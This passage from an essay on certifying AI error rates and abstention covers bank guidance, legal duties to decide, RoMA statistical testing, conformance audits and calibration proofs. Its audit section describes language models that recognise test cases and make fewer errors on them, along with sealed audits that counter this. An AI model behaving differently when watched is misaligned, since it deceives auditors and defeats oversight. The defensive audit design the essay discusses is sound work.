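The change extends to public benefits such as Medicaid, which the Department of Health and Human Services funds. On July 24 the department removed disparate impact from its rules on race and national origin discrimination in funded programmes, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

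### Bank supervisors no longer use the 2011 guidance

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on banks' use of models for 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17. Two other bank regulators issued the same text, and the OCC's version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

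The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that model risk increases with uncertainty about inputs and assumptions. The new guidance keeps much of that approach. It describes good practice as understanding a model's limitations, comparing its outputs with real outcomes (outcomes analysis), and recalibrating when performance falls outside the bank's own thresholds. It also warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests controls such as limits on its use. An abstention threshold is one such limit. A certificate would be a rigorous form of outcomes analysis, although a lender sees repayment only for the loans it made.

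None of this requires a bank to use a tool that abstains. The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as credit scores, but not generative or agentic AI, so it does not apply to a language model that reads loan files. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

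### Duties to decide

A court must decide a case even when a tool abstains from it. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. When the facts remain doubtful, courts apply the burden of proof, and the party who had to prove a point loses on it. Judges can still do this when a tool abstains, so a law requiring abstention would conflict with the judge's duty to decide only if the abstention delayed the judgment.

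Delay can be unlawful in itself. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles detained people to a speedy decision on whether their detention is still lawful. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court awarded Daniel Faulkner, a prisoner, £6,500 because a late parole hearing had kept him in prison for about ten months longer than necessary. A parole authority could not defend such a delay by showing that its software had correctly abstained.

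American benefits law has similar duties. States must pay unemployment benefits "when due", which the Supreme Court interpreted in 1971 as the earliest stage that is administratively feasible. A Medicaid agency that misses the 45-day deadline for a decision may not deny the application for that reason, so it could not treat a tool's abstention as a refusal once the deadline had passed. Before ending welfare payments, an agency must offer a hearing, and the official who decides must state the reasons and the evidence, neither of which an abstention provides.

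In the Colorado unemployment test, "inconclusive" was the right response to a file with missing facts. In a real office, that response would be useful if it led an official to look for them, but it could not be the final decision. If neither the worker nor the employer supplies the missing fact, the official has to apply the burden of proof. In many states, workers who quit must show they had a good reason, while employers who dismiss a worker must prove misconduct. A missing fact can therefore defeat a claim from someone who quit but save a claim from someone who was dismissed. A certified abstention rule is compatible with these duties if it limits when the tool may answer and does not pause the agency's deadline.

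Germany has a rule of roughly this kind for taxes. Its tax code lets the authorities issue a fully automated assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and a taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a designated free-text field on the return. When the authorities use software to select returns for checking, officials must examine those returns and a sufficient number chosen at random. The authorities must also review the system regularly. The code sets no limit on errors among the returns that pass without a check. But if the random sample includes enough of those returns, and the officials' findings are accurate, it provides the data needed for a binomial bound on selective error.

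## Proposals for requiring a certificate, and tests of them

Two proposals from 2026 would give regulators the numerical error limit that Germany's tax code lacks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) bases its scheme on aircraft certification. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) covers how a company might cheat on such a test and how to prevent it.

### A public limit and a test to check it

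Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, divide certification into two stages. First, an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, the range of variation within which the system must behave consistently. For a car's camera, the domain might include glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare this stage to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. The developer then runs a statistical test and gets a certificate only if the upper bound on the failure probability does not exceed the acceptable level.

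This separation is the best part of the scheme. The developer cannot choose the limit after seeing the results, and anyone who repeats the test with the same two settings can refute the certificate.

The test itself, RoMA, comes from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*.

1. Take one input and make, say, 1,000 copies, each with a small random change.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence the network gives to any label other than the one it gave the original.
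3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If not, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises every score to a fitted power, and check again. If they still do not, stop without a result.
4. Use the fitted bell curve to calculate how often the score would exceed a chosen threshold, such as 60%.

For one image in Levy and Katz's experiments, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.60 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so the bell curve predicts that about 4% of altered copies will score above it. The test allows for a kind of abstention, because a changed label below the threshold does not count as a failure. They expect the system to warn its operator when its confidence is that low.

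A later tool, gRoMA, repeats the procedure for a sample of images from one class and averages the results. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) offer it as evidence for certifying safety-critical systems.

### Stability under small changes is not accuracy

gRoMA tests only images that the network already labels correctly. It measures how often a small change would disturb a right answer, and leaves out the answers that were wrong from the start. The network in the gRoMA experiment was 93.7% accurate, yet its scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91% across the ten classes. A buyer who took those scores for accuracy would expect fewer than one error in 200, when the real figure was about one in 16.

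The hypothetical scan tool mislabels 80 of its 1,000 scans when it must answer all of them. gRoMA would exclude those 80 from its test. If small changes to the other 920 scans never affected the tool's answers, it would get a perfect score despite an error rate of 8%. Adding a confidence threshold would not turn the score into a limit on selective error, because the test would still leave out the tool's confident mistakes.

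The method also assumes that scores are normally distributed, and often they are not. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. After the transformation, the method produced a result for 82% of images in one experiment and 90% in another. In *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), Levy, Ashrov and Katz tried the method on two small language models that classify sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with near-synonyms, the scores were normal for 82% of sentences in one model and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normal even after the transformation.

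Levy and Perl suggest that a developer in this position could redefine the input domain, for example by testing synonyms instead of typing errors. A regulator should be wary of that, because real users will keep making typing errors.

The method can still give good estimates when the assumption fails. For typing errors, its estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures. On small networks that allowed an exact calculation, RoMA was also accurate to within one percentage point. But those networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs. In one case the exact failure rate was 10.6% and the estimate was 9.6%, an error that would matter far more if the limit were one in a billion.

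### One failure in a billion

Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, a limit they take from aviation. They work through the procedure but report no measurements.

Even a failure rate of one in a billion *trials* is far below what ordinary testing can show. To show it with 99% confidence using the exact binomial bound, a developer would need about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl propose Hoeffding's inequality instead, whose margin of error is no smaller when failures are rare. Reducing that margin to one in a billion would take ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials.

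The limit in the example is even stricter because it applies per hour. A camera that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so the failure probability for each image can be only about 3 in 100 trillion. Testing in real time would require 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to conventional software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure.

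RoMA avoids these numbers by extrapolating. It fits a bell curve to perhaps 1,000 scores and uses the curve to estimate the probability of a score six standard deviations above the average, where it has no observations. Suppose one altered image in 10,000 makes the network fail completely. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of these. The sampled scores could then fit a bell curve perfectly, and the method could report one failure in a billion when the true rate is 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

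gRoMA's published margin of error has a related flaw. Levy and colleagues used 100 images per class and reported a chance of at most 0.16% that the error exceeded 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality requires firm upper and lower bounds on each score, and they used five standard deviations either side, which they justified by assuming normality. With the only certain bounds, 0% and 100%, the inequality allows a 61% chance of an error that large in the unsafe direction.

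Aviation also got its safe software without running such tests. Its software standard, DO-178, regulates how developers specify, write and trace their code. For AI in medicine or lending, a regulator could keep Levy and Perl's first stage but replace RoMA with a random sample of real cases and a binomial bound. That would work for limits of around 1% or 5%, but not for a limit of one in a billion.

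### A claim with an expiry date

deVadoss, of the InterWork Alliance in Washington, starts from the system in use. He would have the company file a conformance claim, which says that the failure rate is below a limit for a particular mix of cases. It consists of:

- a frozen configuration: the model version, prompts, tools, memory and computing limits
- a declared case mix, such as 70% routine scans and 30% trauma scans
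- the limit on the failure rate
- one confidence level for the initial audit and another for later monitoring
- an expiry, set as a number of cases
- a fallback that takes over if the claim expires, the configuration changes or monitoring raises an alarm

This fallback replaces the whole system, whereas an abstaining tool's fallback handles one deferred case at a time. deVadoss's failure rate also covers every task, so to certify selective error, the auditor would have to count errors among answered cases only.

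He supports the scheme with proofs and with simulations in which all the failure rates are invented. He tested no real AI system, so his simulations show only how large an effect could be under his assumptions.

The company has a reason to misstate the case mix, because the audit draws its cases from the mix the company declares. For example, a tool that is wrong on 2% of routine scans and 12% of trauma scans has a true error rate of 6% in a hospital where 40% of scans are trauma. If the company declares only 10% trauma, the audited rate falls to 3%. With a 5% limit, 400 audited cases and 97.5% confidence, the tool passes if it makes no more than 11 errors, and the false declaration raises its chance of passing from 0.2% to about 46%.

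deVadoss's remedy is a penalty based on the cases that actually arrive. It grows with the squared difference between the declared and real shares, here 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, multiplied by a weight that the regulator chooses. If the weight is ten times the value of the certificate, this lie costs 1.8 times what the certificate is worth. In his simulations, tools that should have failed passed 46% of the time without a penalty and 0.2% of the time with that weight. No finite penalty removes every small exaggeration, because a slight shift in the declared mix brings a gain in proportion to its size but a penalty in proportion to its square. And someone other than the vendor, such as a cloud provider, has to be able to see the real cases.

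### Audits that the system cannot recognise

Some language models behave differently when they detect a test. To prevent this, deVadoss would draw the audit cases from live traffic. Before the first case arrives, the auditor chooses at random which cases to check and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the list while keeping it secret. Experts judge the selected cases afterwards, and the auditor then reveals the list to prove that nobody changed it.

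In one simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% recognised every audit case and made 60% fewer errors on those cases. It passed 74% of ordinary audits with a 5% limit and 0.2% of sealed ones. The method requires judges who are independent of the company and whose work the system cannot observe while it decides. deVadoss has no statistical answer to a company that controls the judges. He also leaves open the case of a system that changes its own caseload, as a lending tool might if its decisions discouraged some people from applying.

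For a first certificate, the auditor could draw the sealed sample during shadow deployment, so that no patient depends on an untested tool.

### Renewing a certificate

Every renewal gives a bad tool another chance to pass. deVadoss simulated 24 successive audits of 400 cases each, with a 5% limit on the failure rate. The tool's failure rate was 2% in 70% of the audits and exactly 5% in the rest, where passing it counted as a false certification.

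| Rule for repeated audits | Chance of at least one false certificate | Share of good tools certified |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 2.5% and halve the permitted chance of error each time | 1% | 21% |
| Permit a 5% chance of error each time | 23% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving soon makes the test impossible to pass. Alpha-investing gives the auditor a budget of permitted error, which shrinks with each test and is partly refilled when a tool passes. It limits, roughly, the share of issued certificates that are false, and deVadoss thinks regulators may care about that share most. But in this simulation it did worse than a flat 5% even on that measure. Under alpha-investing 2.7% of certificates were false, compared with 1.6% under the flat 5%.

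Alpha-investing has the advantage when bad tools are common. If all 24 audited tools were exactly at the limit, testing each at a flat 5% level would produce nearly one false certificate on average, while alpha-investing guarantees an expected number of at most 0.05.

Updates can also make a system worse little by little. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated regulators who approved a long series of updates, and found that simple approval rules often allowed this decline, which drug researchers call "bio-creep". If each update may be half a percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates can take an error rate from 3% to 8%. Comparing every update with the original limit prevents that. The rules that control errors across many approvals assume that the data come from one unchanging population, a weakness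 noted in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020).

Monitoring between renewals catches large changes better than small ones. When deVadoss raised the failure rate from 2% to 20%, his monitor sounded an alarm in every run, after an average of 55 cases. When he raised it only to 8%, the monitor caught the change within the next 1,000 cases in 45% of runs. An expiry date requires a new audit even if the monitor sounds no alarm.

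A lapsed claim could also settle who is at fault. Under American negligence law, breaking a safety rule can itself establish negligence if the rule exists to prevent the harm that occurred. deVadoss argues that using a system after its claim has lapsed could count as such a breach. Similarly, an aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate is valid only while the owner keeps up the required maintenance. He is wrong that European conformity assessment has no expiry. Article 44 of the AI Act limits notified bodies' certificates to five years for products such as medical devices and four years for Annex III uses. Those certificates contain no error rate that a renewal could test.

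### Small groups and the cost of withdrawal

An audit of the overall failure rate can pass a tool that fails a small group badly. In deVadoss's example, a tool fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of all cases, and in 2% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 2.1%. With a 5% limit, an audit of 400 cases passes this tool 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 passes it almost always, because the larger sample only confirms that the average is low.

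If the group's true failure rate is 2%, certifying it separately takes 312 of its own cases to give the tool an 80% chance of passing. A random sample would need 31,200 cases to include that many, since the total is the number needed from the group divided by its share of all cases, here 1%. But if the auditor knows who belongs to the group, experts need to judge only the 312 cases from the group, not the others that arrive in the meantime.

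Error counts also leave out the cost of having people do the work after a system is withdrawn. Suppose a system has deteriorated to an 8% failure rate and people doing the same work fail 1% of the time. Withdrawing the system prevents 7 failures per 100 cases. If a failure costs £1,000, withdrawal is worthwhile only when the human work costs less than £70 per case. In one of deVadoss's simulations, withdrawal after an alarm cut failures from 100 to 84 but raised the total cost from the equivalent of 100 failures to 130.

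### Checking that the uncertainty is genuine

An institution could also feign uncertainty to refuse people it does not want to serve. An accuracy test may miss this, so *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tests calibration instead. If a model reports 60% confidence on a set of applications but is correct on 90% of them, its reported confidence is too low, and the institution may have lowered it deliberately.

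The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers. The company runs its model on them and sorts the results into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. In each bin, the average confidence must be within a set tolerance of the share of right answers. In a test on a credit dataset, the accuracy of a deliberately distorted model stayed at about 92%, but in the affected bin its average confidence and its share of right answers differed by 11 percentage points.

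A lender may not want to show an auditor its model, and the auditor may not trust figures that the lender calculates alone. Confidential Guardian addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to one model, so that it cannot swap in another during the audit. It then proves that this model produced each confidence score, that each case went into the right bin, and that every gap is within the tolerance. The auditor learns nothing about the model except whether it passed.

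The time a proof takes depends on the size of the model. A proof for the credit model took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, or about an hour for 9,000 cases. For a network that estimates age from photographs, Rabanser and colleagues report that a proof takes 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. At that rate, proofs for their 4,741 test images would take 18 days.

The audit covers only the people in the reference data, so it may find nothing if they include few members of the affected group. It also cannot distinguish deliberate miscalibration from accidental miscalibration, so a large gap does not prove bad intent. The auditor must also choose the tolerance carefully. Rabanser and colleagues mention 1 to 3 percentage points for the *average* gap, but the share of right answers in a bin of 50 cases can easily be 7 points off by chance. Applying a 3-point tolerance to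 every bin would therefore fail many well-calibrated models.

A lender can also pass while treating a group badly. Its model may be genuinely uncertain about applicants on whom the lender has little data, and only comparing answer rates and waiting times would show how many of them end up in manual review. The proof applies only to the model that the lender committed to, so someone must still check that the same model handles real applications.

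### A certificate for the scan tool

Suppose a regulator decides that no more than 5% of the scan tool's "normal" labels may be wrong. The limit applies separately to patients under 65 and to those 65 or over, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that any certificates it issues for the two groups are both right. It therefore allows a 2.5% chance of error for each group. (If it issued a single certificate only when both groups passed, each test could use the full 5%.)

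With no errors, each group needs 72 "normal" answers, because 0.95⁷² is just under 2.5%. If older patients receive a tenth of the "normal" answers, the hospital needs about 720 to get 72 for them. Planning for about 870 would be safer, because a random sample of 720 has only about an even chance of including enough older patients.

A good tool would probably fail this minimum test. If 2% of its "normal" labels are wrong, it has a 23% chance of getting all 72 right. For the tool to have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs the 312 cases per group from deVadoss's calculation, with up to 8 errors allowed in each group. A random sample would need about 3,120 "normal" answers to include 312 from each group, or roughly 4,200 scans at the tool's usual rate. Because the hospital knows its patients' ages, experts could instead check 312 answers from each group, 624 in total.

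| Part of the certificate | Terms for the scan tool |
|---|---|
| System | This model version, threshold and scanner |
| Population | Adults scanned in this hospital's emergency department |
| Error limit | At most 5% of "normal" labels wrong, in each age group |
| Minimum answer rate | At least 70% of scans, in each age group |
| Confidence | 95% for the two groups together |
| Fallback | A radiologist reads every deferred scan within an hour |
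| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the system changes or monitoring raises an alarm |

The chest X-ray studies showed that a limit on wrong "normal" labels is not enough where urgent cases are rare. The regulator should therefore also limit the share of urgent scans that the tool labels "normal". Testing the tool against this second limit requires finding enough urgent scans.

### Why the rule needs a minimum answer rate

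Without the 70% minimum, the easiest way to pass would be to answer very few cases. A tool that labeled only the clearest 2% of scans "normal" could collect its 72 correct answers from 3,600 scans, and radiologists would have to read nearly all the rest. If the regulator penalized wrong answers and ignored deferrals, every vendor would have a reason to raise its threshold. In lending, a tool could meet its error limit by answering only the safest applicants and leaving everyone else to wait.

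*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that researchers usually fix one of the two numbers and optimise the other. A regulator would set both, and some tools could not meet them at any threshold because they are not yet good enough for the job.

The minimum answer rate has to apply to each group. If older patients are a tenth of the total, a tool could give answers for 78% of younger patients and no older ones and still have an overall answer rate of just over 70%.

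Testing the answer rate takes little work because nobody has to check whether the answers are right. If the tool answers 336 of 420 older patients' scans, the hospital can be 97.5% confident that the true rate is above about 75%. Adding this test uses up no more of the permitted chance of error, provided that a group must pass both tests to get its certificate.

The minimum answer rate should be a condition for holding the certificate, rather than a daily quota. After a bus crash, many scans may be unusual, and the tool ought to defer more of them. If it had to reach 70% every day, it would have to answer the cases on which it was least reliable. A lasting fall in the answer rate should lead to a review or the loss of the certificate. The threshold should never be lowered without a new test.

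### Cost, false assurance and the choice of limit

Checking 624 scans takes about 310 hours of specialists' time if three of them spend ten minutes each on every scan, and the hospital has to repeat some of that work at each renewal. A large emergency department might manage this, but a small one with 1,000 scans a year would need more than four years to collect 312 "normal" answers for older patients. Several small hospitals could pool their cases, but the certificate would then describe their combined patients, and the tool might do worse than the limit at any one of them.

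Frequent updates multiply the cost because each new version needs testing. A hospital can limit the expense by refusing updates that bring no clear benefit. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes Not Guardrails* that fixed guardrails are poorly suited to a technology as dynamic and varied as AI. This objection applies only partly to the certificate, which fixes the error limit but lets the developer choose the model and the method.

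A certificate may also lead people to think a tool is safer than it is. Engineers can use a crash test at one speed to predict what happens at lower speeds because they understand the mechanics of a collision, but they have no comparable theory for neural networks. Levy and Perl cite tests in which small changes to the wording or format of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Testing a tool on a random sample of real cases measures its error rate directly, without such a theory, but only for the population named in the certificate.

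Even if every test has 95% confidence, more than 5% of the certificates issued can be false. Suppose 100 vendors apply, 90 of them with tools just above the error limit. If each of those tools has a 5% chance of passing, four or five will pass. If the ten good tools each have an 80% chance, eight will pass. More than a third of the certificates would then be false. A regulator could reduce that share by demanding 99% confidence, which takes more test cases, or by charging for each attempt to discourage vendors with poor tools from applying.

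Levy and Perl insist that choosing the limit is a political decision, which neither engineers nor the companies under test should make. They want it set by public deliberation, as aviation's limits were, and they concede that some uses of AI have no accident record to start from. For the scan tool, the regulator would at least have the radiologists' own error rate for comparison. The FDA's pass marks for influenza tests show that an agency can choose such numbers and defend them.

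A deeper objection, which Kaminski raises in *The Developing Law of AI*, is that regulating a technology by its risks assumes that society will use it with only minor adjustments. She adds that harms to dignity, equality and other rights do not fit easily into such a framework. A prisoner may object to having a computer predict whether they will reoffend, even if it is wrong only 3% of the time. The best reply is to decide whether AI may do a job at all before setting an error limit, and to treat the certificate as a condition of use that gives no right to use the system. Legislators could then ban a use even if every vendor could pass the test.
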